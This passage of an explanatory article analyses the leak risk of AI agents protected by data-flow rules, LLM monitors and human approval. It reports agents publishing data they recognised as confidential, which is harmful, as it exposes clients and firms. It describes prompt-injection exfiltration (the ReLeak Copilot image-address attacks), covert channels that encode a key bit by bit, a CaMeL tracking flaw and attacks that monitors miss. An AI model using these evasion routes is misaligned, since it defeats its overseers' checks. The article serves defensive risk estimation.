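# Estimating the leak risk of AI agents guarded by data-flow rules, monitors and human approval

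## Agents, data leaks and the three kinds of safeguard

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary program code carries them out. It acts through tools, which are functions for jobs like searching a mailbox, opening a file or sending a message. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts tools into retrieval tools, which bring information in, and execution tools, which change something outside the agent. An agent with both kinds can leak data by reading a private file with one tool and sending the contents to the wrong person with another. A leak here means that an agent's action causes private data to reach a recipient who is not entitled to it.

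Operators respond by stacking safeguards, typically fixed rules about where data may flow, a second model that judges each action, and a person who approves some of the actions. How often a leak gets past all of them depends on how the safeguards fail together and on what one counts.

The language model never sends an email itself. It asks the surrounding program to send one, and the safeguards can block that request before the program carries it out. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop. The program gives the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to call a tool with certain arguments. If it returns a request, the program makes the call, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again.

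The example from here on is an assistant at an imaginary accounting firm. It reads incoming email, can open client files and can send email, which is its only way of getting anything out of the firm. A guide from the SANS Institute and Amazon's cloud division, summarised in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, warns against giving one agent access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The assistant has all three and could hardly do its job without them.

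### How the data gets out

One route is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read. Suppose a partner at the firm asks the assistant to summarise the week's email, and one of the emails tells the reader to ignore earlier instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The program feeds the partner's request and the emails to the model as one long string. Nothing in that string reliably separates the partner's instructions from the attacker's, so the model may follow either.

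This has worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which many companies use. Researchers at Cato AI Labs published three such attacks on December 3, 2026, under the name ReLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attacker only had to send an employee an email. When Copilot later processed the email for a normal request, it could follow the hidden instructions, collect data the employee could access, and send it to an outside server. The employee did not have to open the email, click a link or approve anything. In one version, Copilot put the confidential text into the web address of an image, and Microsoft's search engine Bing delivered the text by fetching that address. Microsoft has patched all three flaws, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

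Agents can also leak data without an attacker. Costa and colleagues point out that even when all the data is trustworthy, a model can misread what the user wants or make a needless tool call, with results similar to an attack's. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes gave three models access to sensitive data while they did twelve routine office tasks. In a few runs of a staff-onboarding task, agents guessed an email address instead of looking it up, and got the company's domain wrong. When the Singapore institute ran its six tasks, one model met every data-handling criterion in all 60 runs, while the other two did so in 31 and 33. On the six Korean tasks, the first model did so in only 33 of 55 completed runs. So even a careful model's error rate on one set of tasks may be a poor guide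 to its error rate on another.

Leaks are much more common on some tasks. The security company Cyberhaven had five models prepare and publish a product report, with confidential board papers and customer data among the source documents. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports that confidential information became public in 87 of 100 runs. The three open-weight models (models anyone can download) leaked it in 57 of their 60 runs, which leaves 30 of 40 for the other two. The agents often recognised that the material was confidential and published it anyway. The test covered one task at one simulated company, and Cyberhaven sells data security software, so 87% is not an estimate for agents in general. But the result does show that accidental leaks can't be treated as negligible next to attacks. They also happen outside simulations. *A missing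 config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review, read out all of the computer's variables instead, and exposed live passwords.

### One message through the stack

Suppose a client called Brandt writes to ask how its annual accounts are coming along. The assistant opens Brandt's file, drafts a reply and requests the send-email tool, with Brandt's finance manager as the recipient. The file also contains a note from a partner at the firm, who suspects that Brandt's stock figures are wrong and is thinking of dropping the client. The draft repeats the note. (Baek and colleagues built one of their tasks around the same trap. The agent had to send a recap of a meeting to outside attendees, from notes that mentioned possibly suing them.)

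The data-flow rules check the message first. These rules, known as information-flow control (IFC), are deterministic checks that label data by source and sensitivity, keep the labels attached as the data moves, and refuse forbidden flows. In the system that Costa and colleagues built, a label can be a list of the people allowed to read something. When text draws on two sources, only people on both lists may read the result. For example, if A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a summary of the two. Since nobody can tell exactly which inputs shaped a model's output, the basic version of the system gives the output the combined label of all the model's inputs. Just before the email goes out, the program compares the recipients with the list and aborts the call unless every recipient is on it.

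The rules check only labels and recipients, not the email's meaning, and either allow or refuse the message. The same labels and recipients always give the same result. If the assistant had copied in another client, the rules would have refused the message. They allow this one because someone at the firm saved the partner's note under a label that lets Brandt read it.

The next safeguard is the monitor, a learned model that reads a proposed action and decides whether to allow it, block it or escalate it to a person. Many monitors are LLM judges, which are general-purpose language models prompted for a verdict. The judges that Yang (2026) tested in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* received the type of action, the tool, the content and the parameters, and answered with allow, warn, block or review, where review is an escalation. Such a monitor reads the email's text, so it could detect that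 a firm does not normally tell a client that it is about to drop them.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* stresses that an LLM judge is as probabilistic as any other language model. It may therefore miss some cases, and it can return different verdicts on identical input. The model behind the judge can also change without the operator choosing it. When Yang requested one version of Anthropic's Claude Opus as a judge, the service used a different version for 50 of the 112 batches of test cases.

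If the monitor escalates the Brandt email, a person approves or refuses it based on what the approval screen shows. An employee who sees the full text will probably refuse, but one who sees only "Reply to Brandt about annual accounts" will probably approve. People's decisions also vary from hour to hour, and Kim and colleagues warn that frequent prompts tire people into approving without looking. The system's designers choose which actions need a person's approval. Under the SANS and Amazon guide, every high-impact action goes to a person, however confident the software is. In the example, the person sees only what the monitor escalates.

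### What the rates count

A leak attempt is one agent action that would cause a leak if no safeguard stopped it. It can be unintentional, as the Brandt email was. A layer's miss rate is the share of leak attempts it fails to stop, and its recall is the share it stops, so the two add up to one. The joint miss rate of several layers is the share of leak attempts that all of them miss. For the whole stack, this is the residual leak probability.

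Suppose that out of 1,000 leak attempts, the rules refuse 900. Of the 100 left, the monitor blocks 70, escalates 20 to a person and allows 10. The person refuses 15 of the 20 and approves 5. In total 15 leaks get out, 10 that the monitor allowed and 5 that the person approved, so the residual leak probability is 1.5% per attempt. The 10 that the monitor allowed also count as misses for human approval, even though the person never saw them, because human approval did not stop them.

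The monitor's score also depends on whether an escalation counts as a catch. If it does, the rules and the monitor together miss 10 attempts in 1,000, or 1%. If only a block counts, they miss 30, or 3%. The true figure lies in between and depends on how many of the escalated attempts the human reviewer stops. Yang had no data on human reviewers and therefore reported every result both ways.

The choice of unit matters at least as much. Suppose the assistant proposes 50,000 emails a year and the stack misses 1% of leak attempts. The table compares a quiet year, in which 50 of the emails are leak attempts, with a year in which attackers target the assistant and 500 are.

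| Unit | 50 attempts a year | 500 attempts a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leak probability per attempt | 1% | 1% |
| Leak probability per proposed email | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Expected leaks per year | 0.5 | 5 |
| Chance of at least one leak in the year | 39.5% | 99.3% |

The bottom row is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of attempts. This assumes that each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, which isn't true if an attacker finds a message that works and sends it again.

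All four rows describe the same stack. A vendor could truthfully advertise one leak per 100,000 emails while the customer faces a 40% chance of a leak within the year. Only the per-attempt figure describes the safeguards themselves, because it does not change when attackers simply send more of the same attacks. It does not include the number of attempts, so anyone who wants a yearly figure has to estimate that separately. Published rates often use yet another unit. Cyberhaven's 87% is per task, and a task can take many actions, so it cannot be used in a per-email calculation without a count of the actions.

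None of these figures includes false alarms, which are legitimate actions that a safeguard stops or delays. A monitor that blocks every email has perfect recall but is useless. False alarms have to be measured on a separate set of actions. Yang measured misses on 560 actions that should be blocked, and false alarms on 379 that should go through. A leak needs every layer to fail, while a false alarm needs only one layer to fire, so an extra layer can only lower the leak rate and can only raise the false-alarm rate. In the quiet year, 49,950 of the 50,000 emails are legitimate. If the rules wrongly refuse 1% of them and the monitor wrongly stops another 2%, the firm has to deal with about 1,500 blocked legitimate emails, compared with 50 real leak attempts. People switch off safeguards that raise so many false alarms, so the false-alarm rate limits how strict the layers can be, even though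 it isn't part of the leak probability.

### The case for multiplying

The usual argument for stacking safeguards multiplies their miss rates. If the rules miss 10% of leak attempts and the monitor, tested separately, also misses 10%, the argument puts the share that gets past both at 10% of 10%, or 1%. Adding a person who sees every message and also misses 10% lowers the figure to 0.1%. On paper, two or three mediocre safeguards make one very good one, and nobody has to test them together.

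Yang gives a version with measured rates. A rule layer missed 13.4% of the actions that it should have blocked, and an LLM judge missed 10.5%, which multiplies out to about 1.4%. (Those rules matched patterns in the text of an action and did not track data labels, but the arithmetic is the same.)

The multiplication is correct if the monitor misses the same share of the leak attempts that the rules let through as it misses of leak attempts in general. But the monitor never gets a general sample, because the rules have already blocked some wrongly addressed emails before it runs. The remaining attempts are messages like the one to Brandt, with a permitted recipient and a label that indicates no problem. A monitor that catches nine in ten leak attempts in a separate test may not catch nine in ten of these.

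## Which leaks data-flow rules stop and which they let through

The data-flow rules let the Brandt email through because someone at the firm had put the wrong label on a partner's note. Mislabelling is one of several ways a leak can get past the rules, so an estimate of their miss rate has to start with which leaks they can block. Two systems from 2025 established the basic design, FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, and CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues. Both label data and keep the model that plans the work from seeing text that an attacker may have written.

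### Labels and checks

The lists of permitted readers described earlier are confidentiality labels. FIDES adds an integrity label, which marks data as trusted or untrusted. A partner's own request is trusted, but an email from outside the firm is untrusted because anyone could have written it. When the program combines data, an operation known as a join, one untrusted source makes the result untrusted, just as one restricted source shortens the list of readers.

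Before a tool call, FIDES can check that the recipients are on the reader list (the confidentiality check) and that only trusted data led to the call (the integrity check). Suppose a competitor emails the assistant an instruction to forward Brandt's file to an outside address, and the model tries to do so. The confidentiality check aborts the call because the address isn't on the list, though it doesn't keep the model from following the instruction. The integrity check would abort the call even if the address were on the list, because an untrusted email prompted the call.

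An operator can require both checks or accept either one, and the choice affects accidental leaks. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted attacks, and let the send-email tool run if either check passed. They reasoned that when all the data involved is trusted, an email that goes to someone outside the reader list is probably what the user wanted. That makes sense as a defence against attacks, but it lets mistakes through. If a partner asks the assistant to send Brandt its accounts and the model guesses the wrong domain for the address, as agents did in the Singapore institute's tests, no untrusted data is involved, so this policy lets the accounts go to a stranger.

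### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

Once the assistant has read one outside email, the integrity check treats its whole conversation as untrusted and blocks almost every useful action. When Costa and colleagues turned the checks on for a basic agent, its completion rate fell from 75% to 37% on office tasks and from 93% to 20% on Slack tasks.

FIDES and CaMeL get around this with two models. A planner chooses the tool calls but does not normally read untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Suppose a partner asks the assistant to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague. In FIDES this goes as follows:

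1. The planner requests the emails. The program stores their text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model for a summary, which the program stores in a second variable.
3. The planner requests the send-email tool, with the colleague's address and the name of the second variable.
4. The program fills in the summary, checks its label against the recipient, and sends the email.

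An instruction hidden in one of the emails can spoil the summary, but it can't make the planner pick a different tool or recipient. When the planner needs to learn something from the untrusted text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, FIDES lets it query the quarantined model and read an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no.

CaMeL's planner writes a complete program from the user's request before any tool runs. An interpreter then runs the program and attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may receive it (Girrens and Wang, 2026, *SPA*). Each tool has its own policy about those records.

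### What the two designs guarantee

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that once the sequence of tool calls is fixed, changing the secrets in the firm's data changes nothing that an outsider, who can read only public data, can see. The guarantee does not cover what the outsider can infer from which calls the agent makes, from their timing or from the length of network packets.

A stronger property, noninterference, would also cover the choice of calls, since it requires that nothing an outsider sees depends on the secrets. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because in practice it would forbid the agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret. *GIF* (2026) adds that any word in a model's input may slightly affect any later word, so an analysis that requires zero flow either blocks far too much or takes too long to compute.

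In the AgentDojo tests, 152 planted attacks succeeded against a basic agent without checks, and none succeeded against any agent with checks. The second count is zero partly because Costa and colleagues excluded attacks that the policies permit, such as sending a link-free Slack message to people already allowed to read its contents, and attacks that only change the wording of an answer.

CaMeL's structure guarantees that nothing a tool returns can change the planner's program, but a tool's output can still supply the values the program uses. If the program is meant to pay an invoice and an attacker wrote the account number on that invoice, the program will pay the attacker. Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's protection of the data depends on someone having written a correct and complete policy for every tool. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information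 Flow*, note that CaMeL has no proof comparable to FIDES's.

Both designs make agents much less useful. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's policy checks halve its success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Girrens and Wang's system completed 53% of AgentDojo tasks without flow control and 29% with it. An operator who finds that unacceptable will add exceptions, and data can leak through each one.

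### Leaks that the labels and policies permit

A deliberate exception to the labels is called declassification. Suppose the firm exempts calendar entries so that the assistant can tell anyone who wants a meeting when the partners are free. A stranger asks to meet one of them on Tuesday, and the assistant replies that the partner is with Brandt's insolvency lawyer that day. The rules allow the email because everything in it came from a calendar entry.

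*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses a similar calendar assistant to argue that noninterference is too strict for a useful agent. It proposes comparing the agent with a reference version that runs the same plan but never obeys planted text, and counting only the leaks that the reference version doesn't have. By this standard, the assistant leaks if planted text makes it add a password reset code to its email, but not if the text only makes it send the calendar, since a genuine meeting request would have produced the same email. The comparison isolates what an attacker gains from injection. It doesn't catch leaks from a careless exception, because the reference version has the same exception.

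Approvals are exceptions to the rules too, and their wording affects what can leak. Dongol shows that if a person approves "the next email", an injected instruction can use up the approval by making the agent send private data first. If the person approves the exact text, an injected email can go out only if it is identical to that text.

Some systems let a language model decide on exceptions to the data-flow rules. The system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) enforces its rules outside the agent's model but uses a separate model to check whether outgoing text discloses a protected record. In tests, between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items still leaked, depending on the attack. The miss rate of such a "deterministic" layer therefore includes the miss rate of a model.

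Wrong labels do the same damage as deliberate exceptions. In their tests, Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. If a client accidentally copies the wrong person into a thread, that person becomes a permitted reader, and the assistant may send them the follow-up. A missing label is just as bad when the default is "public". If the assistant saves a scanned contract in a new folder that no rule covers, the contract can go to anyone.

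Tool policies can also leave gaps when their writers don't anticipate a leak. The firm's policy for the send-email tool might check the To and Cc fields but not Bcc. Less obviously, it might allow an email to a recipient on the list that links to an image on the attacker's server, with Brandt's turnover in the image's address. When the recipient's mail program fetches the image, it sends the turnover to the attacker. The ReLeak attacks on Copilot used image addresses in much the same way. Costa and colleagues closed this gap in FIDES by refusing any message with an untrusted link.

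### Leaks through untraced channels and through meaning

The assistant can leak a secret by what it does as well as by what it writes. Suppose it holds a standard acknowledgement as public text, and sends it to outside enquirers only when the client they name has paid its bills. The text passes every check, but an enquirer who receives it can infer that the client has paid. Explicit secrecy leaves out this choice between sequences of calls. Timing can also leak information. Dongol shows that even when a person approves the exact text of a reply, an attacker who sees when it arrives may learn whether some private data is identical to that text.

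Other leaks depend on what the reader can infer from a message. Shim and colleagues gave agents a document that mixed real private records with invented ones and asked them to clean it up. The agents deleted the invented records but refused to delete the real ones, so the attacker learned which were real. A stranger could similarly email the assistant a list of ten companies and ask whether each is a client. If it writes "not a client of ours" for nine and "I can't discuss this" for the tenth, Brandt, it has confirmed that Brandt is a client. A system that labels everything the model writes after reading the client list would block this reply, but also many harmless ones. A system that looks for copies of labelled text would find none and let the reply through.

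### Small answers that add up

Fixed-type answers in FIDES carry little information, and FIDES ranks the types by how much they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and an answer with k allowed values at most log₂ k bits. An operator may decide that so little information is harmless and let such answers through regardless of their labels. Costa and colleagues offer this option but did not use it in their tests.

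Suppose the assistant marks each outgoing acknowledgement as low, normal, high or urgent, and the rules let this priority field through whatever its data-flow label. With four possible values, each field carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The assistant can also read a file containing a 128-bit encryption key. An attacker plants an instruction to encode the key in the priority field, with low for 00, normal for 01, high for 10 and urgent for 11, and then sends 64 enquiries. The 64 acknowledgements carry 64 × 2 = 128 bits, the whole key.

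How much a small field matters depends on the secret. After 32 acknowledgements the attacker has half the key, and 2⁶⁴ possibilities remain for the other half. A nine-digit identity number has a billion possible values, or about 30 bits, so 15 acknowledgements are enough. Whether the firm plans to drop Brandt is a single bit, so one acknowledgement reveals it. A limit per message therefore protects the key only if there is also a limit on the total. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) proposes a running ledger meant to cap the total that can leave, even in encodings that nobody anticipated. Bit-by-bit leaks also make attempts hard to count, since none of the 64 emails leaks the key by itself. One workable convention is to count the email that crosses the total limit as the attempt.

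An attacker may not need a special field to learn a secret. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's ordinary answers carry some information about a secret in its input even when the model correctly refuses to reveal it. An attacking model trained to extract this information recovered full Social Security numbers from realistic agents.

Formal proofs allow for small leaks as well. Garby and colleagues designed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label. They proved in Lean, a proof checker, that the language satisfies termination-insensitive noninterference, which means that a secret can affect what an outsider sees only by affecting whether the program finishes. A run that the rules abort counts as unfinished, so an outsider who never gets a reply may learn one bit about the secret.

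Because language models are random, the theorem is about probabilities. For any two possible secrets, the statistical distance between the probability distributions of visible outcomes is at most the average of the two probabilities that the assistant fails to finish. If it fails to finish in 2% of runs when Brandt is solvent and in 4% when it isn't, the distance is at most 3%. If the assistant always finishes, the distance is zero and the outsider learns nothing.

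A leak of one bit per run is harmless only if the attacker can't repeat the run. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL runs its interpreter inside an ordinary retry loop, which CaMeL's flow tracking doesn't cover. An attacker who can make that loop repeat gets one bit each time and eventually the whole secret.

### Flaws in the enforcement code

Garby and colleagues also found a flaw in CaMeL's tracking. Adapted to the assistant, their example is a program that starts with two flags, A and B, both set to yes. If Brandt's balance is above a threshold, the program sets A to no. If A is still yes, it sets B to no. If B is still yes, it emails an outsider.

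When the balance is high, A becomes no, and the program skips the line that would change B. CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch the program takes, so B keeps its public label and the email goes out. When the balance is low, no email goes out, so the outsider can tell whether the balance is high or low, although every label CaMeL checked was in order. Researchers have described variants of this trick for decades. LLMbda stops the run when code that depends on a secret tries to change public state, which brings the leak back to one bit per run.

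Proofs about data flows don't establish how well an agent resists attacks. Garby and colleagues ran an LLMbda agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with enforcement always on, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. A risk estimate for the whole stack therefore needs to allow for flawed enforcement, even when the rules have a formal proof.

### What Tether blocked and what it missed

The most useful figures on how many attacks fall outside the rules come from coding agents. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, November 2026) describes a flow-control system for agents that can run any command on a computer. The text of a command often doesn't reveal what it will do, so the system first runs the command in a disposable layer on top of the real file system and holds back its network requests. It records the command's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating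 system, and translates them into abstract actions such as read, copy and upload. If the policy permits all of these actions, the system applies the file changes and sends the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

Tether's labels move with the data. If an agent copies a confidential customer list over a harmless report, Tether blocks uploads of the report, even though it would have allowed the same command before the copy. When a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data went from the first to the second, so it errs towards false alarms. The policy has 24 rules written in Lean, and Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of it for action sequences of any length, including that data labelled secret never leaves the local network. However, Tether treats a file as public if no labelling rule matches it.

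Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. On MonitoringBenchHonest, it blocked all 199 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 5 of 218 harmless runs (2.3%). On LinuxArena, it blocked all 145 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 69 of 1,372 harmless runs (5.0%). Auto Mode, an LLM judge in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, caught 315 of the same 344 attacks in its default setting. It missed attacks hidden inside scripts, which tracing can expose.

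The 344 attacks are not much like a random sample, since they come from only four kinds of malicious task on one benchmark and at most 81 on the other. Sistla and colleagues also refined their policy by running it on benchmark data. If the attacks were a random sample, zero misses would put the true miss rate below about 0.9% with 95% confidence. The team also tested Tether against an attacking agent, which succeeded 40% of the time in the first round, partly because Tether failed to trace hard links (second names for the same file). After two rounds of repairs, the agent's success rate was 0% on ten tasks.

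The recall of 100% covers only runs in which Tether can trace every action. Sistla and colleagues divide the other runs into two groups. In the first, the agent uses background processes or databases, whose inner workings Tether doesn't trace. A stricter policy can block these runs by forbidding all background processes and database connections, whatever their purpose. In the second, the attack breaks no flow rule, as when an agent quietly sabotages code in a file it is allowed to edit.

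They report each group's size as a percentage of each benchmark's runs but don't say whether those runs include harmless ones. If the percentages are of attacks only, the rest of the table can be calculated from the 199 and 145 attacks within scope.

| What happens to the attack | MonitoringBenchHonest (about 560 attacks) | LinuxArena (about 2,270 attacks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tether traces and blocks it | 199 (35.5%) | 145 (6.4%) |
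| The stricter policy blocks it at the boundary | about 200 (36.3%) | about 1,620 (71.5%) |
| It breaks no flow rule and gets through | about 160 (28.2%) | about 500 (22.1%) |

On that reading, the rules miss 28.2% of all attacks on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other if the operator adopts the stricter policy. An operator whose agents need databases and background processes can't adopt it. If the rules then catch none of the attacks that use databases or background processes, the miss rates rise to 64.5% and 93.6%.

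The false-positive rates of 2.3% and 5.0% are for the ordinary policy on fully traced runs. They can't be quoted next to the miss rates of 28.2% and 22.1%, which depend on a ban on databases that would also stop a lot of legitimate work. Those miss rates also aren't for leaks alone, since many of the attacks aim to damage or alter something rather than send data out.

### Why the miss rate depends on the mix

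A flow guarantee removes whole classes of leak and does little or nothing about the others. The rules' overall miss rate is the average of the miss rates for each class, weighted by that class's share of the attempts. The miss rate is close to zero for a class that the guarantee covers, apart from flaws in the enforcement, and 100% for emails with a permitted recipient and a wrong label. The overall rate therefore depends mostly on the mix of attempts.

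In the earlier example, the rules refused 900 of 1,000 leak attempts. Suppose those 900 were emails to people not on the reader list, and the other 100 were like the Brandt email. The firm then gives the assistant a better address book, and the next year only 100 emails are addressed to people not on the list. The rules refuse all of those and again let through 100 like the Brandt email. Their miss rate has risen from 10% to 50%, although the rules haven't changed and the same number of leaks gets through. The rate also rises if an attacker works out which recipients the rules permit and stops trying the others.

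## Why multiplying miss rates gives the wrong answer

A monitor's miss rate depends on the mix of leak attempts too, and the rules change that mix before the monitor reads anything. The exact formula for the two layers together, known as the chain rule, allows for this:

joint miss rate = P(rules miss) × P(monitor misses, given that the rules missed)

If the rules miss 200 of 1,000 leak attempts and the monitor misses 90 of those 200, the joint miss rate is 200/1,000 × 90/200 = 90/1,000, or 9%. A third layer adds a third factor, its miss rate on the attempts that both earlier layers missed.

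The second factor should be the monitor's miss rate on the leak attempts that the first layer missed. People who multiply separately measured miss rates instead use the monitor's miss rate on all leak attempts. The two rates are equal only if the layers' misses are statistically independent.

### Covariance and phi

The error in the product has a simple formula. Let p₁ be the rules' miss rate, p₂ the monitor's miss rate on the same attempts, and p₁₂ the joint miss rate. Give each attempt a score A, which is 1 if the rules miss it and 0 if they stop it, and a score B that does the same for the monitor. The average of A is p₁ and the average of B is p₂. The product AB is 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is p₁₂. The covariance of A and B is, by definition, the average of AB minus the product of the two averages. Therefore:

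p₁₂ = p₁p₂ + covariance

If the covariance is positive, the product is too low. If it is negative, the product is too high.

A covariance is hard to interpret by itself because its possible size depends on the miss rates. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, called phi (φ) for scores of 0 and 1. The standard deviation of such a score with average p is √(p(1 − p)), so:

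p₁₂ = p₁p₂ + φ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) apply this formula to stacked defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. They warn that phi can't reach 1 unless the layers have equal miss rates, since otherwise one layer must miss some attempts that the other catches. The same phi can therefore mean almost complete overlap for one pair of layers and partial overlap for another. They also warn that the formula requires both layers to judge the same input, which isn't the case if one layer rewrites a message before passing it on.

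### Two monitors with the same miss rate

Suppose the accounting firm is choosing between two monitors and tests both on the same 1,000 leak attempts. In 800 of them, the assistant tries to send data to a recipient the labels forbid. Another 150 go through approved channels, like the Brandt email. The last 50 involve data that nobody labelled, like the scanned contract in the new folder. The rules stop all of the first 800 and none of the rest. The table gives the expected number of misses.

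| Kind of attempt | Attempts | Rules miss | Monitor A misses | Rules and A both miss | Monitor B misses | Rules and B both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden flow | 800 | 0 | 8 (1%) | 0 | 96 (12%) | 0 |
| Approved channel | 150 | 150 | 60 (40%) | 60 | 1.5 (1%) | 1.5 |
| Unlabelled data | 50 | 50 | 30 (60%) | 30 | 0.5 (1%) | 0.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 98 (9.8%) | 90 (9.0%) | 98 (9.8%) | 2 (0.2%) |

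The rules miss 20% of attempts and each monitor misses 9.8%, so multiplying gives a joint miss rate of 20% × 9.8% = 1.96% for the rules and either monitor. The true joint miss rate is 9.0% with monitor A, more than four times the product, and 0.2% with monitor B, about a tenth of it. The phi coefficient, which measures the correlation between the rules' misses and the monitor's, is 0.59 for monitor A and −0.15 for monitor B.

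Monitor A catches 902 of the 1,000 attempts, but its good overall score comes mostly from the 792 of those that the rules would have stopped anyway. The firm would do better with a monitor that missed 20% of all attempts, about twice as many as monitor A, if all its misses were forbidden flows, because the rules would stop them.

Monitor A is still worth having. Alotaibi and Ahmed express the benefit of a second layer as the first layer's miss rate, p₁, times the share of those misses that the second layer catches. For monitor A, that is 20% × 55%, or 11 percentage points, which lowers the miss rate from 20% to 9%. If the two layers' misses are positively correlated, the benefit is smaller than the one calculated by multiplying their miss rates, but the monitor still helps if it catches anything the rules miss.

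If the firm knows only the two overall rates, it can work out limits on the joint rate. The attempts that both layers miss are a subset of the attempts that each one misses, so the joint rate can't exceed the smaller of the two. There is also a minimum when the rates add up to more than 100%, because the two sets of misses then have to overlap. In symbols:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ p₁₂ ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

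For miss rates of 20% and 9.8%, the joint miss rate can be anywhere from 0 to 9.8%, and phi can range from −0.16 to 0.66. Monitor A is close to the upper limit. The lower limit on the joint rate is above zero only when the layers are so weak that their miss rates add up to more than 100%. If one layer misses 70% and the other 60%, for example, at least 30% must get past both.

Yang's measured miss rates of 13.4% and 10.5% multiply to 1.4%, but on their own they are compatible with a combined miss rate anywhere from 0 to 10.5%. With any number of layers, the upper limit is the miss rate of the best single layer, and an operator who wants to claim a lower rate needs evidence about how the misses overlap.

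### Why some attempts are hard for every layer

Software engineers dealt with the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program separately and a voter compares the outputs. Its supporters expected the programs to fail independently, so a majority would almost never be wrong at once. The method was expensive, but according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with it again because language models have made programs cheap to write.

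Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that separate work does not lead to independent failures. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input x, which is a measure of how difficult x is. If two programmers work without any contact, the probability that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². For a random input, the probability that both fail is the average of θ(x)². By the definition of variance:

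average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the product of the two failure rates, and the second, a variance, is the error. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so even programs written in complete isolation fail together more often than the product predicts, averaged over all the pairs of programs that people might write.

Eckhardt and Lee use two coins to show why multiplying probabilities can give the wrong answer. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, and multiplying gives a probability of 0.25 for two tails. The true probability is half of 0.4² plus half of 0.6², or 0.26. The coins don't influence each other, but when one lands tails, the second condition is more likely to hold, so the other coin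 is more likely to land tails too.

The gap can be far larger when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a toy example with five possible inputs. One input makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure, while the other four are difficult to varying degrees. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. Multiplying the rates for two programs gives 0.0034%, but both fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. This is because the first program can fail only on one of the four difficult inputs, and when it does, the second fails with probability 64%.

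The theorem is about averages, so it may not hold for a particular pair of programs. Two programs may happen to fail on entirely different inputs, in which case the product of their failure rates is higher than the chance that both fail. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to a fair coin that lands heads twice in a row.

It also treats both programs as draws from the same population, which poorly describes label checks combined with a language model. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the theory to programs that teams develop by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the covariance of the two functions replaces the variance. The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, so joint failures can in theory be rarer than if the programs failed independently.

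The two monitors fit this model, with x as the kind of attempt. The rules' difficulty is 0 for forbidden flows and 1 for the other two kinds. When the rules' difficulty rises from 0 to 1, monitor A's rises from 1% to 40% or 60%, depending on the kind, while monitor B's falls from 12% to 1%.

Monitor A seems the more realistic of the two. If the assistant sends Brandt's file to an unknown address, a program that checks a list and a model that reads the message can both detect the wrong recipient. Both have much less evidence of a problem when the email goes to Brandt's own finance manager and is about Brandt's own accounts. If the monitor can see the data labels, a wrong label may also lead it to make the same mistake as the rules.

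The firm has some reason to hope that its monitor will be closer to monitor B. A language model might stop the Brandt email because of its text, while the rules stop a forbidden flow however persuasively an attacker words the message. The firm could also develop its monitor on the kinds of attempt that the rules let through. Positive correlation is a sensible default assumption for two layers that nobody has tested together, but it may not hold for every pair.

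Alotaibi and Ahmed's results are consistent with the default. They built a stack of seven defences and compared its measured miss rate with estimates from testing defences one at a time. The estimate was too low in every comparison precise enough to tell. But their attacker adapted to the whole stack, so correlation may not be the only reason.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

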